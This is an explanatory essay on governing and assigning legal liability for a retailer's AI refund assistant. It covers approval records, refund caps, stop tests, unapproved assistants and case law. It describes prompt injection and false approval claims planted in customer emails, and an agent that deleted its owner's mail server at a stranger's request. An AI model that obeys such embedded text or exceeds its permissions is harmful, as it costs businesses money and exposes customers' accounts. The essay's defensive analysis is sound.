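The retailer can write its decision down on one page. COSO's sample entry for an inventory of AI tools is a useful start. It describes software that extracts details from invoices, and lists the owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and criticality. Its owner is "AP Ops", a department, despite COSO's advice to name owners. The entry is also only an inventory, so it has no caps, login, stop procedure or expiry date. A record for the refund assistant might look like this:

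| Item | What the retailer approves |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Look up orders, request refunds to the original payment method and open tickets. The assistant may not change a customer's email address. |
| Caps | £50 per refund, £100 per customer per month and £3,000 per day. Anything above these goes to staff. |
| Login | A service account that only this assistant uses, with no power to change caps or write to the approvals log |
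| Message sources | Emails to the main support address, once the mail software has authenticated the sender and matched them to a customer |
| Model and instructions | The current version of each, with the results of the retailer's tests |
| Named owners | The head of customer support for the assistant and the head of payments for the refund rules, each with a deputy |
| Other signatures | Finance for the caps, security for the login and data protection for the use of customer records |
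| Stop procedure | The manager on duty in either team can disable the login without asking the other. Unpaid refunds wait for staff. |
| Expiry | Six months after approval, when the payment system starts rejecting the login unless the signatories have renewed it |

The record is useful only if the systems match it, so somebody outside customer support should compare the two every month. They should also compare the list of approved agents with the agents actually running, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

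The retailer should test the stop procedure before launch. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes how administrators can revoke permissions or disable a blueprint, the template for agents' identities. But in Beede's tests, a Slack assistant could still use GitHub after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Cline's old token also kept working after the company believed it had revoked everything. The retailer should disable the login, have the assistant request a £1 refund on a test order, and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The payments team also needs a way to block the login in its own system, in case the controls on the assistant fail.

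An expiry date means somebody has to review the approval even if nobody has reported a change. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its work. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. A review after six months could have found the excessive access and the new dependencies, but only if the reviewers checked what the agent could do instead of signing the old form again.

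If the approval expires because someone forgot to renew it, all of the day's 200 refund requests go to staff. The retailer can send reminders a month ahead and choose an expiry date outside its busy season. It should not renew the approval automatically, because the expiry date is meant to make someone review it.

### Changes that reopen the approval

Some changes should not wait for the six-month review:

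| Change | What it affects | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | What an email can make the assistant do | Customer support, security and the owner of the system involved |
| A higher cap or a new exception | How much the retailer can lose | Payments and finance |
| A new model or rewritten instructions | How often the assistant proposes a bad refund | Both named owners, after fresh tests |
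| A new mailbox or chat channel | Who can reach the assistant, and how reliably the retailer can identify them | Both named owners, security and data protection |
| A new program that acts on the assistant's tickets | Where a stranger's words can end up | Security and that program's owner |
| A named owner leaves | Who answers for the assistant | The successor, after reading the record |

Adding a mailbox can allow a new group of people to influence the assistant through their messages, even if it looks like a minor administrative change. An internal mailbox may also bring in requests from employees that the assistant's refund rules were not written to handle.

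A vendor can change the model without the retailer doing anything. COSO suggests that companies may need vendors to notify them of changes, or may need to verify the changes independently. In one of its illustrative cases, a vendor's update makes a contract-reading tool less accurate, quarterly monitoring detects the problem, and the legal team restores the old version within 24 hours. Quarterly checks are too slow for refunds, because a fault that appears just after one check could last three months. The retailer could instead run 50 test emails with known correct answers every morning, using a copy of the assistant that can't pay anybody, and stop the live one if the results change sharply.

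The retailer can let the head of support approve small wording changes to the instructions once the tests pass, and reserve the full process for changes to what the assistant may do. If every spelling correction needed five signatures, staff would stop reporting edits. COSO recommends keeping a version history of prompts, with approvals and a way to return to an earlier version. Changes that make the assistant safer don't need a meeting, so the head of payments should be able to lower a cap or remove a tool at once and explain afterwards.

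### Assistants that nobody approved

A support employee can connect an assistant to a shared inbox in minutes without asking anyone, which seems to make approval optional. COSO calls such unauthorised tools "shadow AI" and recommends regular scans or surveys to find them. These help, but surveys find only the tools people admit to using, and an assistant can pay refunds for weeks before the next scan.

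It is better for the payments team to refuse callers it hasn't registered. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry. If the retailer registers an assistant only after the signatories complete its approval record, the employee's unapproved assistant can still read the inbox and draft replies, but the payment system rejects its refund requests. The employee then has a reason to ask for approval, and the payments team doesn't have to discover the assistant to block its requests.

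This works only if the payment system can distinguish an assistant from a person. An assistant that uses an employee's login looks like a trusted employee. NIST notes that companies may struggle to distinguish customers from agents that use their credentials, and that software running under an employee's local account undermines the record of who did what. The retailer can reduce the problem by forbidding maker credentials wherever staff build their own agents. Microsoft warns that event-driven agents will then fail, which helps here because an unapproved inbox assistant is an event-driven agent. The payment system can also require a code from an employee's phone before each batch of refunds, and apply daily caps to employees' logins as well as the assistant's.

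Registration does not protect systems that accept requests from anyone. If the ticketing system opens a ticket for every incoming email, an unapproved assistant can create tickets by sending mail. It can also disclose customers' details in its replies without using the payment system, so the team that runs the mail server needs its own list of approved programs.

Staff will also look for ways around an approval process that takes three months. The retailer could offer a quick route for assistants that only draft replies for an employee to send. This route would require one manager's approval, a security check and an approved mailbox. An employee who wants the assistant to pay refunds would still need approval from the head of payments.

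## Who answers in law when the automation causes a loss

If £420 is refunded to someone who lied, the retailer's approval record shows who signed for the assistant, but not who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. People often confuse liability with responsibility, which is a duty to do something, and accountability, which is a duty to explain what happened and put it right. The retailer's head of payments is responsible for keeping the refund cap at £50. If a bad refund gets through, she is accountable for finding out why and fixing the rule. But a customer who loses money will normally sue the company, and the company will pay.

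The assistant itself can't be liable. An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out in *Agentic AI Part II*. The firm expects American courts to apply existing rules from agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes.

The sender who lied about the supervisor is the obvious person to pursue. In England he has probably committed a crime, since the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to machines as well as to people. A command embedded in a message is harder to classify. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that gaps in cybercrime law leave indirect prompt injection uncovered, because the attacker doesn't need a stolen password, only a sentence that the agent reads. In either case the retailer may never find the sender, and the loss then falls on the retailer, its vendor or a customer.

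### The organisation answers to outsiders

One position is that whoever offers an assistant to the public is legally responsible for what it does, as a shop is for its staff. The best-known decision supporting this position is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out such claims. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

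The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It reasoned that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another, or to check one against the other. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

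This is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada neither explained how its chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal also seems to have added up the two ticket prices incorrectly, making the damages C$10 too low. In a message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A higher court would probably reach the same result on these facts, because a company that could deny responsibility for its own website would owe its customers very little.

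California has barred a similar argument by statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law therefore covers vendors as well as the organisations that use their products. The law firm Baker Botts, which gives the effective date as 1 January 2026, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because the claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

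American law on automated transactions is much older. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* as a model statute in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under the official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The drafters also foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts free to adapt the definition.

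Suppose the retailer also sells in one of those states, and its assistant offers a customer $60 in store credit for a broken kettle. If she accepts, the retailer can't escape the agreement just because no employee saw the offer.

The Act also lets a customer undo some of her own mistakes. If she cancels the wrong order, and the assistant gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the cancellation. She must report the error promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. The retailer can prevent most of these disputes by having the assistant ask her to confirm. The customer's right to undo mistakes doesn't cover the assistant's own, which the Act leaves to any security procedure the parties agreed on, their contract and the general law of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the practical implications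 of these provisions as largely untested.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

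In an example about refunds, the CMA advises businesses to design the assistant around customers' statutory rights and any more generous returns policy, to have an experienced person review its exchanges regularly, and to correct its prompts quickly when it gets decisions wrong. The main danger in this example is wrongly refusing a refund. If the retailer responds to the £420 fraud by making its assistant treat every complaint as suspect, it may lose less money to fraud but break the law by refusing refunds it owes.

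### When somebody deceives the assistant

The sender of the £420 email misled the assistant by inventing an approval. If the assistant promises him the money and the retailer then discovers the lie, he can't use the reasoning in Moffatt's case, where Air Canada's chatbot misled an honest customer, because he couldn't reasonably rely on a promise he got by lying. Cases involving a third party are harder, such as when a thief writes in a customer's name and gets her money or her account.

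Sometimes a customer can recover her money without proving anything about the assistant. Suppose a retailer owes her £420 for a returned order, and the assistant sends the money to a thief. The retailer would normally still owe her £420, just as it would if a clerk had handed the cash to the wrong person. After paying her, it would have paid out £840 in total and would have to try to recover £420 from the thief.

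The American rules on electronic agents also help the customer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic message is attributable to her only if she, or someone or something acting for her, sent it. The retailer could use its security procedure as evidence that she wrote the email, and she could respond with evidence of forgery. If the assistant accepted a forged From address without checking it, the retailer has little evidence that she asked for a new email address on her account.

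Deception matters more when the customer's claim depends on negligence. The retailer will argue that the thief caused her loss, which AB 316 still allows it to do. She will reply that the retailer should have expected thieves to write to its inbox. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports her, arguing that an organisation using an agent knows or ought to know of such harm because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. By October 2026 the retailer could have read about the Instagram takeovers and seen the National Cyber Security Centre's online warning about prompt injection, so it would struggle to persuade a court that a false claim in an email was unforeseeable.

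She would still have to show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposed framework for lawsuits over AI agents, suggests how a court might judge this. In one of its cases, an agent turns criticism into a personal attack and publishes it without human review. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system allowed publication without detailed permissions or a review step.

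At the retailer, the corresponding steps are its decision to let the assistant issue refunds, the model's proposal to pay £420, and the payment without review. A retailer that limited refunds to £50 and to the original card could defend its choices fairly well, even if a thief still managed to steal money. It would be much harder to defend letting the assistant's login issue unlimited refunds because the model had scored well in tests. *Acting with AI* is a scholarly proposal rather than settled law, but a court deciding an ordinary negligence claim would probably ask similar questions.

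Courts have had little opportunity to decide who is liable when an AI assistant causes a loss. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the lack of established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents as an open challenge. The lawsuits that commentators discuss often don't involve an outsider deceiving a company's assistant. For example, Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites Amazon's case against Perplexity, which is about an AI browser making purchases without authorisation.

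A 2026 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog examines consumer losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. A reimbursement scheme can shift the victim's loss to others. If the criminal deceives the victim's AI agent instead, the payment may still be legally authorised, although the victim made no judgement at the time. "Reasonable care" and "gross negligence" describe human behaviour and don't transfer easily to software. The retailer's assistant spends the company's money, not a consumer's, but a court would have the same difficulty deciding whether the assistant was careless to act on the story about the supervisor.

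### The vendor answers for a defective product

The opposing view is that the vendor should pay, because it designed the assistant, profits from it and can fix it for every customer at once. The main support for this view is product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove carelessness.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) clearly covers AI systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear what counted as a product. But if an update substantially changes an older assistant, the new directive treats it as a new product from then on. The British retailer is outside the EU, but it could have customers there.

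The directive covers software whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

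The directive is also clearer about deception by outsiders than the rules on the retailer's side. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, so the vendor couldn't owe less because a thief exploited the weakness. It could owe less if the victim's own negligence contributed, and the directive gives failing to install security updates as an example. A vendor might try to extend this to a customer who left two-factor authentication off.

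The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard without access to the model, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely, which she can do without explaining how the AI works.

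Whether vulnerability to prompt injection counts as a defect is open to argument. A customer can say that the public expects a support assistant not to give her account to a stranger. The vendor can reply that nobody knows how to build a model that always resists manipulation, so the public isn't entitled to expect one. The directive excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That excuse looks hopeless here, because researchers have discussed prompt injection since 2022, even if vendors can't fully prevent it.

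A stronger defence is that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so Muse Spark wouldn't be defective just because it did worse than Claude Opus 5 in tests of prompt injection. A court would have to decide how much resistance to these attacks the public is entitled to expect, and it has no accepted standard to use.

The vendor has a stronger defence when an email contains a false claim than when it contains a hidden command. A model that follows a hidden command has plainly failed at something the vendor trained it to do. Accepting a false claim that a supervisor approved £420 is a mistake a trusting employee might make, and the vendor can also argue that the retailer should have connected the assistant to an approvals log.

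The company that sells the assistant often buys the underlying model from another company. A victim can then sue both for the full amount if the model is a defective component. The model's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the assistant's manufacturer gave it. A maker whose model behaved normally could argue that the mistake was giving the model a refund function without a limit.

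The retailer could also count as the manufacturer. The definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. If the retailer's developers built the assistant around a bought model, or perhaps if they gave a bought assistant dangerous new powers, a customer could sue the retailer under the same law that covers its vendor.

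### Losses that product liability leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, and covers these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including psychological harm that medicine recognises;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes.

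The directive doesn't create liability for pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage to property) or for invasions of privacy. Pure economic loss can be recovered only if another law covers it.

The retailer therefore can't use the directive to recover the £420, because it is a company and lost only money. A customer in Ireland whose account is taken over is only slightly better placed. The loss of €80 of store credit to the thief is probably pure economic loss, and his reading her home address is a privacy infringement. Neither kind of harm gives her a claim under the directive by itself. She would have a claim if he permanently deleted family photographs she had stored in the account, or if the episode caused her a medically recognised psychological injury. She might have no financial loss from the photographs if she could restore them from a backup at no cost.

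An account takeover on a social network is more likely to result in lost photographs than one at a kettle shop. But even on a social network, the directive would not compensate someone just because a stranger had read her private messages.

*Agents of Chaos* summarises proposals from legal scholars for a second route, unjust enrichment, under which courts could order a company to give up profits it made unjustly at others' expense. The scholars hope that this, together with product liability, would give developers a financial reason to build safer products. The retailer would have to show that the vendor's profit was unjust, which is difficult if the assistant mostly worked and the retailer chose to buy it.

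### What the vendor's contract leaves

The retailer's claim against the vendor therefore depends mainly on their contract. secureagentics complains in the AI security newsletter *Update 46 who is actually accountable* that AI providers ship technology with known flaws and disclaim liability in their terms of service. Goryachev cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. Both sources are blogs rather than legal studies, and contracts differ, so the retailer has to check its own contract.

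If the retailer pays £200 a month, a limit of 12 months' fees caps the vendor's liability at £2,400. That would cover five refunds of £420, but not the full loss if attackers used up the assistant's £3,000 daily allowance. To recover anything, the retailer first has to show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor may have promised very little about how the model handles hostile emails.

The directive prohibits such limits against an injured person, so an Irish customer with a valid product claim could recover the full amount whatever the retailer had agreed to. The prohibition does not cover the retailer's own financial losses. A vendor can therefore face no cap on liability for a customer's deleted photographs but owe the retailer very little for thousands of pounds in bad refunds.

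The retailer has the most leverage before it signs. If a salesperson claims that the product "stops" prompt injection, the retailer can ask the vendor to put that promise in the contract, and a refusal would be a reason to doubt the claim. The retailer can also ask for notice of model changes, access to the vendor's logs after an incident, and a higher liability limit for breaches of customers' data.

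*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the economic theory of accident law to judge such arrangements. Liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. Where several parties can reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them from liability gives that party too little reason to invest in safety.

Both the retailer and the vendor can reduce the harm. With a few days' work, the retailer can restrict refunds to the original card, which the vendor can't do because it has no access to the payment system. Only the vendor can retrain the model. Suppose better training would cost it £1 million and save each of 50,000 shops £40 a year. The shops would gain £2 million in the first year, but the vendor would gain nothing unless it bore some of their losses or charged more for the safer model. Shops might pay more if they could compare models properly,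 but the published attack rates come from different tests.

This is a good argument against a contract that leaves the vendor with almost no exposure. It doesn't justify making the vendor pay for every loss, because the retailer would then have little reason to set a refund cap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that a contract between vendor and operator doesn't allocate any loss to the outsider harmed. It finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in each part of an AI agent.

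### Personal data and wrongful refusals

A customer whose account is taken over may have a better claim under data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which for customer accounts is normally the retailer. The vendor is usually a "processor", which handles the data on the retailer's behalf.

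The controller must protect the data with security appropriate to the risk. It must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. That risk can be hard to judge. Help Net Security reports that attackers could have seen private messages and dates of birth in the Instagram accounts, but that Meta had no evidence of what information, if any, they had accessed.

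A person who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation, including for distress. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The retailer therefore has to explain why it let an email change the address on an account without confirmation from contact details already on file, and blaming the thief is not enough. The vendor also has security duties and may be liable if it neglected them. The product liability directive leaves all of these rights in place, so a person can still be compensated for the privacy loss that the directive excludes.

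Not every bad refund triggers these duties. If a real customer lies about a supervisor and receives £420 on her own card, the retailer loses money, but nobody gains unauthorised access to personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions, can also apply to refusals. Refusing a £30 refund probably isn't significant enough, though if the law entitles the customer to the money, one could argue that the refusal has a legal effect, which would be enough. Locking a trader out of the account she uses to earn a living is a stronger case. Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still contest significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention. For an ordinary refund, the customer's simplest argument is usually that consumer law entitles her to the money.

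The EU's AI Act adds little, and it gives neither the retailer nor its customer a right to compensation for a bad refund. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Retail refunds are not on the list. An assistant that forwards employees' requests for access to a folder would normally fall outside it too, although one that evaluated the employees' behaviour might not. The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, but this does not affect assistants they never covered. The Act also requires providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

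### Applying the rules to the retailer

The table applies both positions to the £420 refund and the account takeover, assuming that the retailer bought its assistant from a vendor and that no special contract terms apply.

| What happened | Claim against the retailer | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A customer invents a supervisor's approval and receives £420 | None, because the retailer is the one that lost money | The retailer may claim under the contract, up to any limit |
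| A thief collects £420 that the retailer owes a customer | The customer can still demand her £420 | The retailer may claim under the contract, up to any limit |
| A thief takes over a customer's account, reads her address and spends her store credit | She can ask for the credit back and seek compensation if the retailer's security was inadequate | She may have a data protection claim, but product liability probably doesn't cover these losses |
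| The assistant refuses £420 that a customer is entitled to | She can demand the money, and the CMA may act if such refusals are common | She has no obvious claim, and the retailer has only its contract |

If an outsider has a good claim, it is against the retailer first. This is fair to the customer, who didn't choose the vendor and can't see which component failed. The argument for vendor liability matters mostly afterwards, when the retailer tries to recover some of what it paid. Instagram's users didn't face this division between two companies because Meta built and operated the assistant and owned the recovery system behind it.

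To recover anything, the retailer must establish why its assistant paid. If the model obeyed an embedded command despite the vendor's promise of protection, the retailer has an arguable case against the vendor. If the model accurately recorded a false claim and the retailer's own payment rules accepted it, the vendor has a good defence. The retailer can't distinguish these cases from the payment log alone, because it shows the same £420 in both.

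*Acting with AI* expects the evidence in such disputes to include configuration files, the operator's prompts, records of model changes and platform logs. The retailer needs the original email, the exact model version and instructions, the proposed refund and the payment system's reason for accepting it. A retailer that deletes these records after 90 days may have nothing to show the vendor when a customer's claim arrives. Under the product liability directive, the customer has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. But the records also contain customers' personal data, so the retailer can't keep every email forever. It could keep the full evidence for disputed payments and account changes, and delete most ordinary correspondence sooner.

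## Dividing responsibility between the operator and the workflow owner

Once the retailer has absorbed the £420, it has to decide whether customer support, as the operator, or the payments team, as the workflow owner, is responsible for the loss. The decision determines whose budget covers it, who has to fix the fault and which manager will be more careful in future. No court will settle the question, because both teams belong to the same company, but if the retailer had hired an outside firm to run its inbox, the dispute might well end up in court.

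### Four principles

One view is that whoever granted the authority should be accountable for its use. The stranger could move £420 only through an assistant that could request refunds, and the head of support provided one to shorten her queue. This principle is easy to apply, since the approval record names her, and it makes people think before they grant permissions. Microsoft similarly says that the customer grants a Security Copilot agent its autonomy and the customer's administrator sets its identity and permissions. But authority can be granted sensibly and still be misused. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge.

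The test of who could have avoided a loss most cheaply works between two teams as well as between the retailer and its vendor. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) set out the test, with the aim of minimising the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Suppose the payments team could have prevented the £420 loss with a day's work on one rule, while support would have needed a month to rebuild the assistant. Charging the loss to payments gets the rule written, while charging it to support leads to a month of work or, more likely, no change.

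*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of people who send AI agents to use online platforms on their behalf, similarly recommends assigning responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope, the platform for negligent authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't determine a single liability rule. Applying the test also requires an estimate of what prevention would have cost, and after a loss each team will probably argue that the other could have prevented it more cheaply.

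English judges once tended to hold responsible whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on the highway with its forefeet tied, and a wagon ran it over. He had been careless, but he still won because the driver could have avoided the donkey. Under the same principle, whoever had the last effective check on a wrongful refund is accountable for it. That party is closest to the payment, and every earlier mistake would have been harmless if the check had worked. But a clerk who lacks time, evidence or the power to refuse has no effective check, and blaming her would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

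Cloud computing companies use a fourth principle, under which the two sides agree on a list of duties and each answers for its own. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, such as its buildings and machines, and leaves customers responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as who can open their files. Each side knows its duties before anything goes wrong. If both sides fail in their duties, both are accountable, and the retailer doesn't have to attribute the loss to a single cause.

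### Current lists for AI agents

AWS now uses the same wording for its own AI agent product. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also sorts agents into four groups by how freely they can act and how much human oversight they have, so that customers can match their controls to the risk. The analyst firm theCUBE Research doubts that the old division of responsibility works for agents. It argues that cloud companies could divide duties by layer of infrastructure, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers.

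The most detailed attempt so far to divide responsibility is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. The framework divides an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component.

In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection tricks a customer-facing chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for keeping its customers' systems apart. The application developer is accountable for guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could use and for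 responding to the incident. CoSAI wants people to ask which layers' controls failed and who must repair them, instead of whose fault the incident was.

This is better than an argument between three suppliers, but CoSAI doesn't follow its own rule when an agent works alone and people handle only the exceptions. In that case, it has the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of a failure to laws and contracts, so the retailer can use its list to identify who neglected a duty, but not to determine who pays.

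Another model, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), starts from five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestration provider, application provider and AI customer. It adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability.

Both models help the retailer deal with its vendor but do little to help with the retailer's own two teams, because each treats the organisation using the AI as a single party. CoSAI's tables have one "End User/Organization" column for the support team that connected the assistant, the payments team that trusted it and the clerk who approved the refund, so the retailer has to divide the responsibilities in that column itself.

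### Four ways to lose the £420

Suppose the payment system releases refunds above £50 whenever a ticket's "approved" field is set to "yes", and the assistant can write to that field. The assistant reads the sender's claim that a supervisor approved the refund and enters "yes". The support team gave the assistant access to the field, so the authority principle counts against that team. But the payments team chose to release money based on the field, could easily have used the approvals log instead, and ran the last check. The payments team deserves most of the blame, because a team that relies on a field to release money should find out who can write to it.

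The case is different if support gave the assistant a supervisor's login, which can issue refunds of up to £500. The payment system applied the supervisor's limit correctly and had no way to detect that software was using her account. Support is responsible under all four principles, because it granted the authority, could have avoided the loss by requesting a service account, and disabled the later check by disguising the assistant as a person. If the payments team had ignored requests for a service account for six months, support would have a fair complaint, but it could still have stopped the assistant from issuing refunds in the meantime.

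The vendor might also have changed a default. Its product used to send every refund above £50 to staff, but an update let the assistant pay them itself, and nobody told the retailer. The head of support never granted that authority, so the authority principle points to the vendor, which could also have prevented the loss by emailing the retailer about the change. But a £50 cap in the payment system would also have been easy to add, and would have worked whatever caused the bad request. A list would give each party a share of the responsibility: the vendor for notice, support for testing the assistant after updates, and payments for the cap. The retailer may recover little from the vendor under its contract. Between the retailer's two teams, payments is more at fault, because it relied on another company's setting as the only limit on the retailer's refunds.

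Finally, suppose a payments clerk approved the refund. Her screen showed "refund of £420, approved by supervisor", but she couldn't open the original email, which stayed in the support system. The last-check principle doesn't make her accountable, because she had nothing to check the summary against. The head of payments is accountable, for having let clerks approve refunds on a summary. Support could probably have prevented the loss more easily than anyone else, by attaching the email to the ticket.

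| How the £420 went out | Granted the authority | Cheapest prevention | Last effective check | Listed duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule trusted a field the assistant could write | Mainly support | Payments | Payments | Both |
| The assistant used a supervisor's login | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| The vendor changed a default | Vendor | Vendor or payments | Payments | All three |
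| The clerk never saw the email | Head of payments | Support | Head of payments | Both |

The principles give the same answer when the team that creates a danger is also best placed to remove it, as with the borrowed login, but they can conflict when a different team could have caught it.

A formula doesn't remove the disagreement. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) defines a "responsibility tensor", a table of numbers **R**[*p*, *ω*, *d*] between 0 and 1, in which *p* is a party, *ω* a harmful event and *d* a dimension of responsibility. Each dimension *d* has a weight. For the writable field, suppose the retailer uses two dimensions, granting authority and ease of prevention. It scores support 0.7 and 0.2, and payments 0.3 and 0.8. If the dimensions count equally, the weighted totals are:

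- Support: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45
- Payments: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Payments would bear £231 of the £420. If granting authority is weighted 0.7 and prevention 0.3, the totals swap and support bears the £231. Choosing the weights therefore still means choosing between the principles. The paper sensibly recommends recording the weights explicitly, and the retailer should do so before a loss, when neither team knows which weights will favour it.

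### A help desk that gave out passwords

The closest human precedent is a lawsuit by Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, against Cognizant, the IT services firm it hired in 2013 to run its employee help desk. On 11 August 2023, somebody phoned the desk pretending to be a Clorox employee. Clorox sued in July 2025 for $380 million plus punitive damages.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations. The caller asked for a new password for Okta, the service employees use to log in. When the help desk told him to connect to the company's private network first, he said he had no password for that either, and the desk reset both. Over several calls that day, the desk also reset his second authentication factor twice and changed the phone number that received login codes. The attacker then used the same method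 on the account of an IT security employee, which gave him privileged access. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within three hours but had to take its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand.

The procedure Clorox had given the desk required workers to send callers to a self-service tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and the caller's MyID username. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) adds that they then had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox, which has recordings of the calls, alleges that the worker did none of this, although Cognizant had repeatedly given assurances that its staff followed the procedure.

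Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blames Clorox's internal security for failing to contain the attack.

TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's four claims against Cognizant: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

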